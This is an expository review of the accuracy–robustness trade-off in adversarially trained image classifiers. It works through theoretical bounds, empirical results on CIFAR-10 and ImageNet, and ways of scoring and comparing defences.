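Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which no method can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of η = 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

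An attacker with a limit of ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. Their mean becomes −0.03y, the same as for the other class, so classifying by their average now gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

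δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the bound is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

The 19% can be derived by counting errors on 10,000 images, treating the weak features together as always right. The strong feature is wrong on 500 images, and on these it indicates a different label from the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only 100 mistakes, so it can choose the strong feature's label on at most 100 of those 500 images, or one in five.

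The attacker now reverses the weak features on all 10,000 images. On the 9,500 where the strong feature is right, the weak features now disagree with it. These images look just like the clean ones on which the strong feature was wrong, so the classifier still sides with the strong feature in only one case in five and gets 1,900 right. On the other 500 images, both kinds of feature point to the wrong class, so the total stays at 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%. If the classifier instead made its 100 mistakes on clean images where the features agree, it would gain less under attack.

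At 96% clean accuracy, the bound rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% clean and robust accuracy, so in this example giving up about five points of clean accuracy makes the classifier almost fully robust.

### The assumption behind the theorem

The result depends on how the data are built. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the attacker can make the weak features indistinguishable from those of the other class, so no classifier can be both robust and very accurate, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge. More training data or a larger network wouldn't help, but limiting the attacker to smaller changes would. At ε = 0.01, the average of the weak features would still have the correct sign about 98% of the time.

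The theorem is therefore relevant to photographs only if they also contain many weak clues that a small perturbation can reverse, and if the remaining clues are not enough on their own. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. When they trained ordinary classifiers on only the most informative pixels and then added less informative ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This shows that the mechanism operates in a simple linear model, but not that every classifier must trade accuracy for robustness.

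People seem to show that robustness need not cost accuracy, since they recognise objects accurately and don't notice small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile clues that people ignore.

### How far apart the classes are

A robust and accurate classifier can't exist if images of different classes lie too close together. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, the input is a single number and the class alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfectly accurate classifier can be fooled on every input, while a classifier that always gives the same answer can't be fooled but is wrong half the time.

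Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image sets have this problem. For each image they found the nearest training image of another class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The table gives the smallest of these distances.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit ε | 0.1 | 0.031 |
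| Smallest distance between training images | 0.737 | 0.212 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | 0.812 | 0.220 |

Two images can be perturbed into the same image only if they are within 2ε of each other, where ε is the limit on the perturbation. For CIFAR-10, 2ε is 0.062, less than a third of the smallest distance between images from different classes. MNIST images from different classes are also more than 2ε apart, even at the larger ε of 0.3 that many evaluations use.

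Yang and colleagues then prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and chooses the nearest. An unmodified image of a frog is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves the image by less than r, it is still less than r from the frog class and more than r from the others. The distances also change no faster than the image does, so the classifier has the limited slope that designers of Lipschitz networks aim for.

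However, "the frogs" here means every possible frog image, and a designer has only 5,000 of them. Choosing the class of the nearest training image instead works poorly on CIFAR-10, because two photographs of frogs can differ greatly in their pixels. The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it from the training images. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on all new images.

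The distances are also weaker evidence than they look, because a large difference in one pixel is enough to put two images far apart. The data in Tsipras and colleagues' example would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two images of opposite classes are practically certain to differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, and 2ε is only 0.12. Yet Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier for those data is both robust and very accurate. Wide gaps in a finite sample therefore don't show whether a robust classifier must lose accuracy on new images.

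Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods. Adversarial training, TRADES and a related method all produced networks that did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for the latter two methods and improved both their clean and robust accuracy on test images. If the trade-off were purely a property of the data, dropout should not have improved both.

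### Too few training images

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when the model could represent a perfect, fully robust rule. A model with more weights than training examples can fit those examples in many ways. In the paper's analysis, training finds the fit with the smallest weights, and adding correctly labelled examples can make that fit worse.

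Suppose the true output is the first of three features plus the third, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), which give the first feature no weight. If we add the example (1, 1, 0), also with its correct output of 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1). The first feature now has half its correct weight, but the second feature also has a weight of ½ when it should have none.

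If the first feature has a variance of 1 in ordinary data and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. If both variances are 1, it falls to 0.5. The increase also disappears once there are enough examples to rule out all but the correct weights.

If this explanation is right, the loss of accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only when there were more. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to show what would happen with millions.

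Raghunathan and colleagues propose robust self-training as a remedy. The designer trains an ordinary network, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then trains a robust network on both the original and the newly labelled images. The added labels keep the robust network close to what the ordinary one learned. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried, with the largest gains on the smallest sets.

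### Whether the definition is too strict

The usual definition of robustness requires a network to give every perturbed image the original image's label. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues argue that this requirement creates part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Suppose 60% of people would call a blurry picture a cat, and a small perturbation lowers that to 45%. An ideal model would output both figures correctly, but adversarial training penalises it for changing its output. Pang and colleagues instead compare the output for each perturbed image with that image's true class probabilities, so an ideal model has no error on either clean or perturbed images. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so training has to estimate them.

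Some evidence suggests that attacks can make an image's original label doubtful. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 network. They estimated that people's robust accuracy would level off near 90% at 8/255, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. This is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because an attacker can create ambiguous images that lie between the real ones. But Bartoldson and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of about 74%, so doubtful labels explain only part of its errors.

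Other researchers keep the definition and change what the network learns. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) give each class a second class for its attacked images, so CIFAR-10 has 20 classes during training. At test time, a prediction of "attacked frog" counts as "frog". They report 95.01% clean accuracy, about the same as an undefended network, and say they are not trying to match the most robust models.

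Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, use similar extra classes but let each image belong partly to its original class and partly to the matching extra class. A comparison of four forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 prompted their approach. For more than 80% of the test images, the four networks either all resisted the attack or all failed, which suggested to them that the shared training objective was at fault.

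Merging each extra class with its original, such as "attacked frog" with "frog", produces an ordinary ten-class classifier, so any limit on all classifiers still applies. Extra classes can make training easier, but they can't remove a conflict in the data. They also complicate testing. An attack that moves an image from "frog" to "attacked frog" raises the loss without changing the final label, so a fair test must treat each pair as one class.

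### More data and larger networks

The largest improvements have come from extra or generated images, as Wang and colleagues concede in their paper on extra classes. They estimate that methods that don't use these images still typically lose more than 10 points of clean accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a very large network with images from a diffusion model. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues released. Both measures rose, by 6.5 and 29.7 points, so the older network was not at a fixed limit on the trade-off between them. The improvement also fits the finite-sample explanation, but the two networks differ in too many ways to tell how much of it came from the data.

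*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) gives a more controlled comparison of network sizes. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with the same procedure and no extra images. Robust accuracy is for perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 95.09% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
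| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 95.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 90.91% | 39.79% | 31.49% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 86.40% | 45.09% | 37.51% |

When both networks are trained at 8/255, the larger one loses 9.0 points of clean accuracy, compared with 11.0 for the small one, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 6.2 points higher. When the larger network is trained at 4/255, it is about as robust at 8/255 as the small network trained at 8/255, and its clean accuracy is 6.8 points higher. However, all the AutoAttack figures are low for adversarial training, so the training procedure was probably not the best available.

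### Training across several limits

Hou and Liu's method trains one network at limits of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The network receives the limit as an extra input, which rescales and shifts its internal values. They report that this single network matches or surpasses networks trained separately for each limit.

The ResNet-18 version has a reported clean accuracy of 93.85% and a reported accuracy of 45.16% under PGD at 8/255. Both figures are higher than those for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, but the extra input was set to no attack for the clean images and to 8/255 for the attacked ones. A real defender wouldn't know which images had been attacked. With the input fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44%.

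Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the accuracy of Hou and Liu's network falls to 25.28%, 6.0 points below that of the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255. Even the ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 does better on both measures, with 88.51% clean accuracy and 26.78% under AutoAttack. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers the measured accuracy of Hou and Liu's network by 19.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, so testing with PGD exaggerated its advantage. The claim fails by a wider margin for the larger network, with 24.47% under AutoAttack against 37.51%.

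Varying the perturbation size helps more clearly in one-step training. Teymourian and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM images at a fixed 8/255 can learn to resist perturbations of particular sizes. Its accuracy under FGSM was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Their method draws a random step size for each pixel and adjusts the range to the curvature of the loss. They report that it prevents this failure and gives higher clean accuracy than earlier one-step methods, with equal or better robustness.

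Designers can also vary the limit from image to image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images that the network labels correctly but mislabels after an adversarial change of only 0.8/255. Shrinking the training perturbations for these images hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable size improved clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore loses at least some accuracy without gaining robustness.

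### Mixing a robust classifier with an accurate one

Designers can also keep the robust network unchanged and average its class probabilities with those of an accurate, undefended network. This works if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a mixture averages the outputs of a robust network and an undefended one, with weights of 70% and 30%. On an attacked picture of a cat, the robust network gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, while the undefended network gives "dog" 1. The average for "cat" is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the label stays correct. On an ordinary picture of another cat, the robust network gives "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.45, which is wrong, but the undefended network gives "cat" 1. The average for "cat" is then 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.615, so the mixture corrects the robust network's mistake.

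In *MixedNUTS* (2024), Bai and colleagues strengthen this effect by transforming the robust network's logits so that its confident predictions count for more. They report 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about the usual level for an undefended network, and 69.71% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the mixture raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. Storing and running two networks takes more memory and computation than using one.

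Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, combines two kinds of final layer in one network. The usual layer computes weighted sums, which respond to subtle differences between classes but also to perturbations. The alternative measures the distance from an image's features to a typical example of each class, and is more stable but distinguishes classes less well. Wang uses the first layer's predictions to adjust the typical examples, and chooses the label using the distances. This step introduces sudden jumps and hides gradients, so Wang also attacks smoother substitutes for the network, including the original network without the new layer. Wang reports that the addition makes several leading adversarially trained networks more robust.

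## Comparing the accuracy lost with the robustness gained

Papers on defences usually report how many percentage points of clean accuracy the defence lost and how many points of attack success it removed. On MNIST, defensive distillation seems to have removed about 318 points of attack success for each point of accuracy it lost. The original attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%, while clean accuracy in Carlini and Wagner's rebuilt version fell only from 99.4% to 99.1%.

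Carlini and Wagner adapted an attack to distilled networks that succeeded 96.4% of the time, so there was no robustness gain to weigh against the loss of 0.3 points in clean accuracy. Testing with a weak attack overstates the gain, and no formula for combining the gain with the accuracy loss can correct that error.

### Why the points are not interchangeable

Even when robustness is measured with a strong attack, losing one point of clean accuracy increases errors by a larger proportion on some datasets than on others. On MNIST, where 99.3% accuracy is typical, it raises the error rate from 0.7% to 1.7%, or 2.4 times as many mistakes. On CIFAR-10, where 95% is typical, it raises the error rate from 5% to 6%, or a fifth more mistakes. Both classifiers mislabel 100 more images out of 10,000, so the two losses are equal if each mistake costs the same amount of money. But people who rely on the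 MNIST classifier will notice the change much more, because it goes from failing once in 143 images to once in 59.

An attack success rate can fall even when a defence adds no robustness, because its denominator is the number of images classified correctly before the attack. If an undefended classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 60 of those, the attack success rate is 63% and 35 images are still labelled correctly. A defended classifier might mislabel 20 of those 60 images before any attack, leaving 75 labelled correctly. If the attack then flips the other 40, its success rate is only 53%, but the same 35 images are still labelled correctly. The defence has lowered clean accuracy by 20 points without improving robustness. Robust accuracy is 35% in both cases, which makes it the better figure to compare with clean accuracy.

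### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of all the images a classifier might meet. If the true accuracy is A and the test set has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(A(1 − A)/n)

The standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 images is 0.08 percentage points when the accuracy is 99.3%, 0.22 points at 95% and 0.5 points at 50%. The true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. Robust accuracies are often near 50%, so they are less certain than clean accuracies measured on the same images. Some evaluators run slow attacks on only 1,000 images, which raises the standard error at 50% to 1.6 points.

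Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. The ordinary MNIST network made about 60 errors and the distilled one about 90. If the distilled network got 80 images wrong that the ordinary one got right, and the reverse happened on 50, the difference of 30 images would have a standard error of about √(80 + 50), or 11 images. If the distilled network instead made all of the ordinary network's mistakes and 30 more, the standard error would be only about 5.5 images. The loss of 0.3 points is therefore probably not just due to which digits are in the test set.

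This calculation leaves out differences between training runs, since retraining a network from different random starting weights slightly changes its accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues trained each network three times. For standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report a spread of 0.23 points in clean accuracy and 0.37 points under AutoAttack. Their own method reached 47.94% under AutoAttack, 0.22 points ahead of the best of the four methods they retrained. That lead could easily be due to chance, because the spread was 0.25 points for their method and 0.22 for the other.

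### Three ways to average

Several published scores combine clean accuracy A and robust accuracy R into one number. The arithmetic mean, (A + R)/2, weights the two equally, so a model with no robustness can still get a respectable score. For example, an undefended network with 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy scores 47.5.

The harmonic mean, 2AR/(A + R), gives that network a score of zero. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) introduced it as the Harmonic Robustness Score in *On Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that no well-defined measure of the trade-off existed. The formula has since also been called the Natural-Robustness Ratio, which Wang and colleagues, in their paper on extra classes, credit to Gowda and colleagues (2024).

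Devaguptapu and colleagues used the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy to compare networks trained without any defence. Proxyless-NAS, designed by an automatic search, had 97.92% clean accuracy and 3.22% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The arithmetic mean of these is 50.6, but the harmonic mean is only 6.2. DenseNet-169, designed by people, had 94.74% and 26.21%, for a harmonic mean of 41.1. That score is probably far too high, because other evaluations at the same limit find that undefended CIFAR-10 networks keep about 0% to 1% accuracy, which would bring DenseNet-169's harmonic mean close to zero.

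The geometric mean, √(A·R), lies between the other two. Nurlanov and colleagues use it for certified models, with the average certified radius in place of R. They divide the radius by the largest one they consider, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and count misclassified images as having a radius of zero. The geometric mean suits this case because the unit chosen for the radius can't affect the ranking; doubling every radius, for example, multiplies every score by √2.

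The arithmetic mean of accuracy and average radius can rank two models differently depending on the unit used for the radius. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average radius of 0.10, and another has 0.72 and 0.16. The first model has the higher mean, 0.45 to 0.44. Halving the unit doubles the radii to 0.20 and 0.32, and the second model then has the higher mean, 0.52 to 0.50.

### A tie that depends on the formula

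In this example, one CIFAR-10 model has 78% clean accuracy and 39.6% robust accuracy, and another has 70% and 42.05%. These figures are close to those of the gradient-penalty and adversarially trained networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column of the table shows how many points of clean accuracy equal one point of robust accuracy under each score, starting from the 78% model.

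| Score | 78% clean, 39.6% robust | 70% clean, 42.05% robust | Clean points per robust point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58.8 | 56.0 | 1.0 |
| Geometric mean | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 52.5 | 52.5 | 3.9 |

The models have the same harmonic mean, but the 78% model's arithmetic mean is 2.8 points higher. The exchange rates in the last column explain why. The derivative of the harmonic mean is 2A²/(A + R)² with respect to R and 2R²/(A + R)² with respect to A. Their ratio is (A/R)², which is 3.9 for the 78% model. For the geometric mean, the ratio is A/R. The less robust a model is, the more clean accuracy it can lose for another point of robustness without lowering its harmonic or geometric mean.

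Devaguptapu and colleagues also define a weighted version, for users who care more about one kind of accuracy:

(β² + 1) · A · R / (β²A + R)

With β = 2, which gives more weight to robust accuracy, the 78% model scores 43.9 and the 70% model 45.7. With β = ½, the scores are 65.3 and 61.8. A designer could therefore make either model score higher by choosing β after seeing the results.

Their last variant divides the harmonic mean by the ratio of the network's weight count to that of a baseline from the same family. This penalises size severely, because a network with twice as many weights as the baseline needs twice the harmonic mean to tie with it, which is impossible if the baseline scores above 50.

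These disagreements also arise in comparisons of published models. Wang and colleagues list two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, trained with the methods FAT and OAAT. The FAT network has 87.97% clean accuracy and 43.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the OAAT network has 80.24% and 51.06%. The FAT network's arithmetic mean is 0.3 points higher, but its harmonic mean is 3.8 points lower.

Combined scores also depend on the attack and the perturbation limit. Levi and Kontorovich tested customised adversarial training, which varies the perturbation size and the label for each training image. Its accuracy was 89.61% on clean images, 73.38% under PGD and 34.78% under AutoAttack. The harmonic mean of its clean and robust accuracy is 80.7 under PGD, the highest of the eight defences they compared, but 50.1 under AutoAttack, the lowest. For their own method, which gives attacked images separate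 classes, the harmonic mean falls from 69.4 to 56.4. For standard adversarial training, it falls from 66.4 to 64.2. Levi and Kontorovich rank their method above standard adversarial training on another balanced score, F1-robust, by 0.710 to 0.657, but standard adversarial training has the higher harmonic mean under AutoAttack.

In Wang and colleagues' tests under AutoAttack, the ranking of standard adversarial training and TRADES depends on the perturbation limit. Standard adversarial training has the higher harmonic mean at 4/255, by 72.2 to 69.8. The two are nearly equal at 8/255, at 59.8 and 59.6, and TRADES leads at 16/255, by 31.3 to 23.5.

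### How many inputs would have to be under attack

A user can replace these abstract weights with a question about the service that will run the model, namely what share of its inputs an attacker will have altered. If that share is q, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · A + q · R

Setting this equal for two models gives the share at which they break even:

q = ΔA / (ΔA + ΔR)

where ΔA is the clean accuracy that the more robust model gives up and ΔR is the robust accuracy it gains. For the 78% and 70% models, ΔA is 8 and ΔR is 2.45, so q = 8/10.45, or about 77%. Below that share the 78% model makes fewer mistakes, and above it the 70% model does.

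The arithmetic mean is the expected accuracy when half of all inputs are under attack, so it ranks the 78% model higher. The harmonic mean implies a share that varies by model. It trades clean accuracy A against robust accuracy R at the same rate as expected accuracy does when a share q = A²/(A² + R²) of inputs is under attack. This share is 80% for the 78% model and 73% for the 70% model. Ranking these models by the harmonic mean is therefore like assuming that attackers alter about three inputs in four.

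The break-even calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, whether or not an attacker caused them. It also assumes that attackers choose images at random from the same mixture as ordinary users, use attacks as strong as AutoAttack, stay within 8/255, and attack equally often when the defence changes. The robust accuracies also have to be right, and a stronger attack could lower one more than the other.

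The assumption that all mistakes are equally harmful matters most in practice. If a mistake caused by an attacker is k times as harmful as an ordinary one, the formula becomes ΔA/(ΔA + kΔR). The break-even share for the two models then drops from 77% to 25% with k = 10, and to 3% with k = 100. The assumption that images are chosen at random is also doubtful. An attacker who can submit any image and test it first on a copy of the model will send only images that work. Many such images exist for both models, so the extra 2.45 points would offer very little protection.

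The same formula applies to the choice between using a defence and using none. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison, the undefended network had 89.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The 78% model loses 11.4 points of clean accuracy and gains 39.6 points of robust accuracy, so it makes fewer mistakes than the undefended network once more than about 22% of inputs are under attack. If the undefended network had the more usual clean accuracy of 95%, this threshold would be 30%.

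### Scores measured against a baseline

Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, score a model by how much it reduces the errors of a reference model. They studied photographs spoiled by noise, blur or weather, and no attacks, but the formula can be applied to attacked images as well:

½ · [(E₀ − E)/E₀ + β · (C₀ − C)/C₀]

Here E is the model's error rate on ordinary images, C is its error rate on corrupted ones, and E₀ and C₀ are the reference model's error rates on the same two sets. A positive score means the model is better than the reference overall. Because the score divides by E₀, the same loss of clean accuracy counts for more when the reference model is more accurate. Losing one percentage point lowers the clean part of the score by 1.43 on MNIST, where the reference model is 99.3% accurate, but by only 0.20 on CIFAR-10, where it is 95% accurate.

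The result depends heavily on β. Setting β = 1 gives equal weight to the two relative changes. Bennabhaktula and colleagues also propose β = C₀/E₀, to allow for the greater difficulty of reducing errors on spoiled images. In their experiment this was 2.81, and almost every version of their network then beat the reference. But with β = C₀/E₀, C₀ cancels and the score becomes

½ · [(E₀ − E) + (C₀ − C)] / E₀

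This is the change in the arithmetic mean of the two accuracies, divided by a constant, so it ranks models exactly as the arithmetic mean does.

For attacked images instead of spoiled ones, the 78% model's score depends heavily on β. The reference is again the undefended network, with 89.4% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The score is −0.34 with β = 1, so the defence appears to do more harm than good, but it is +1.33 with β = C₀/E₀.

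DEEPSEC, a testing platform presented at a leading security conference in 2019, splits the change in clean accuracy into two counts. Predictions corrected are the test images that the original model got wrong and the defended model gets right, and predictions sacrificed are the reverse. The difference between the two counts gives the net change in clean accuracy. In the distillation example, with 50 corrected and 80 sacrificed, the net loss is 0.3 points, but 130 images changed between right and wrong. A user who has tuned other software to the original model's mistakes may care about all 130. Readers can also calculate the standard error from the two counts.

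DEEPSEC's measurements of robustness are much less reliable. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) objects that it tested each defence with adversarial examples made for undefended models, so none of the attacks took the defence into account. He also finds attacks and defences implemented incorrectly, which greatly understated how well they work, as well as faulty statistical analyses and no report of variance. He concludes that the platform's general claims about attacks and defences are invalid.

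He also objects that DEEPSEC averaged the results of many attacks when it should have used the most effective one. In Croce and Hein's tests, for example, the k-winners-take-all network averaged 43.0% accuracy across the four attacks in AutoAttack and the adversarially trained network averaged 46.7%, so the two look similar. But an attacker needs only one attack to work on each image. When an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, the accuracies are 18.5% and 44.0%.

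The counts of corrected and sacrificed predictions use only unmodified images, so the choice of attack doesn't affect them. But an incorrectly implemented defence would distort them too, and unless the variance is reported, readers can't tell how much the counts would change if the network were retrained.

### Curves instead of single points

Most defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, so a single pair of clean and robust accuracy scores depends on the chosen setting as much as on the method. In *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) propose comparing whole curves. They plot each possible set of weights for a network by its average loss on ordinary images and its average loss on attacked ones. The useful weights lie on the Pareto frontier, where neither loss can be reduced without raising the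 other.

To trace the frontier, they train the same network several times, each time minimising

ξ · (loss on attacked images) + (1 − ξ) · (loss on ordinary images)

for a different ξ between 0 and 1. They show that every exact solution lies on the frontier. At exactly 0 or 1 this can fail, because training then ignores one of the losses, so they use values very close to the ends. They also summarise each architecture by how much the ordinary loss rises between the most accurate and the most robust end of its curve. In practice, training a deep network finds only approximate solutions, so a measured curve shows what a training method achieved and not the limit of the architecture. A weighted sum can also miss parts of the frontier that curve inwards.

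Levi and Kontorovich published such a curve for their method on CIFAR-10, plotting accuracies instead of losses. The weight λ sets how much the attacked images count in training, and robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Weight λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.81% | 18.40% | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 95.70% | 34.56% | 50.8 |
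| 1 | 95.01% | 40.08% | 56.4 |
| 2 | 93.52% | 42.97% | 58.9 |
| 4 | 93.24% | 44.47% | 60.2 |
| 8 | 92.56% | 45.91% | 61.4 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 21.7. Raising it further to 8 lowers clean accuracy by another 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 5.8. Above 10, training began to fail. The main results use λ = 1, so a reader who saw only those would not know that the method can reach almost 46% robust accuracy while keeping clean accuracy above 92%.

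The choice of λ also affects comparisons with other methods. Levi and Kontorovich's TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. Its overall accuracy equals that of the λ = 1 network when 44% of inputs are under attack, and that of the λ = 8 network when 52% are. They also varied the balance between clean accuracy and robustness in TRADES, and found that it could not match their own method's clean accuracy without losing almost all its robustness. Their method is therefore the better choice for users who need very high clean accuracy, and TRADES for those who need more robustness than the λ = 8 network provides.

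Curves also allow methods to be compared at equal clean accuracy, where the more robust one is better under any exchange rate between accuracy and robustness. Nurlanov and colleagues varied the weight of the ordinary loss in their certified training method and in an earlier one. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, their method's average certified radius was 18% of the largest radius they considered, compared with 9% for the earlier method. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the figures at 38% clean accuracy were 14% and 7%.

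The drawback is that a curve with eight points takes eight training runs, and adversarial training is already slow. Evaluators who don't have the computing power for that many could still train each method at two or three settings and check whether one is ahead throughout.

### Which undefended model to compare with

The measured drop in clean accuracy depends on which undefended model the defended model is compared with, and many papers don't report one. Bunzel compiled VanillaBench in July 2026 to supply the missing references. It covers 186 defended models from RobustBench, which measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Most of the reference accuracies come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The table gives the average drop in percentage points for each reference.

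| Reference model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best undefended model | 12.01 | 7.71 | 29.47 | 17.88 |
| Best as of the defended model's year | 11.92 | 7.70 | 29.40 | 17.76 |
| Median of the ten best | 11.79 | 7.50 | 27.19 | 16.73 |
| Median of all listed models | 11.41 | 7.11 | 24.34 | 9.48 |
| Same or similar architecture | 7.59 | 3.50 | 17.47 | 8.52 |
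| Same architecture only | 7.92 | 4.04 | 13.96 | 8.52 |
| Number of defended models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average defended model has 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12.0 points lower than that of the best undefended model, but only 7.6 points lower than that of an undefended network of similar design. More than a third of the 12-point gap therefore comes from comparing different kinds of network. The 7.6-point gap is the better measure of what the defence itself does to accuracy, while the 12-point gap is what a company loses on average if it could otherwise deploy the best undefended model.

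Comparing a defended model with the best undefended model of its year, instead of today's best, makes little difference on average, because undefended CIFAR-10 models had already reached 99.37% by 2019, but it matters for the oldest defended models. The network that Mądry and colleagues released has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, which is 6.4 points below the best undefended result listed for 2018 and 12.4 points below today's best.

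The matched comparison is approximate because Bunzel found published accuracies for exactly the same architecture in only 90 cases and used a related architecture in another 94. For WideResNet-70-16, which many of the strongest defences use, the substitute is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has a published accuracy of 95.34%. An undefended WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better, so the calculated loss of accuracy for these defences is probably too low.

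MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an accurate one, loses the least clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It is only 0.1 points less accurate than the substitute for its undefended counterpart, but 4.3 points less accurate than the best undefended model. With the Euclidean limit, one defended model is 0.4 points more accurate than its match. When Bunzel excludes the substitutes, every defended model in that group is at least 0.8 points less accurate than its undefended counterpart. Using substitutes can also make the loss look larger, since excluding them lowers the average loss on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

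The comparison with the best models also has a weakness, because some of those models used extra training data. Bunzel recalculated the references without models labelled as using outside data, but the best ImageNet accuracy stayed at 91.0%. That is the score of CoCa, which was trained on billions of outside images, so the source website's labels must be wrong, and Bunzel acknowledges that they are imperfect. Much of the 17.9-point gap on ImageNet may therefore reflect the amount of training data.

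Some captions in the VanillaBench paper also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more reliable because they match the accuracies other papers report for the same models.

The ten most robust models in each group do better than the average, but they still lose substantial clean accuracy compared with the best undefended model: 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 13.1 points on ImageNet. RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024, so these figures don't cover later defences.

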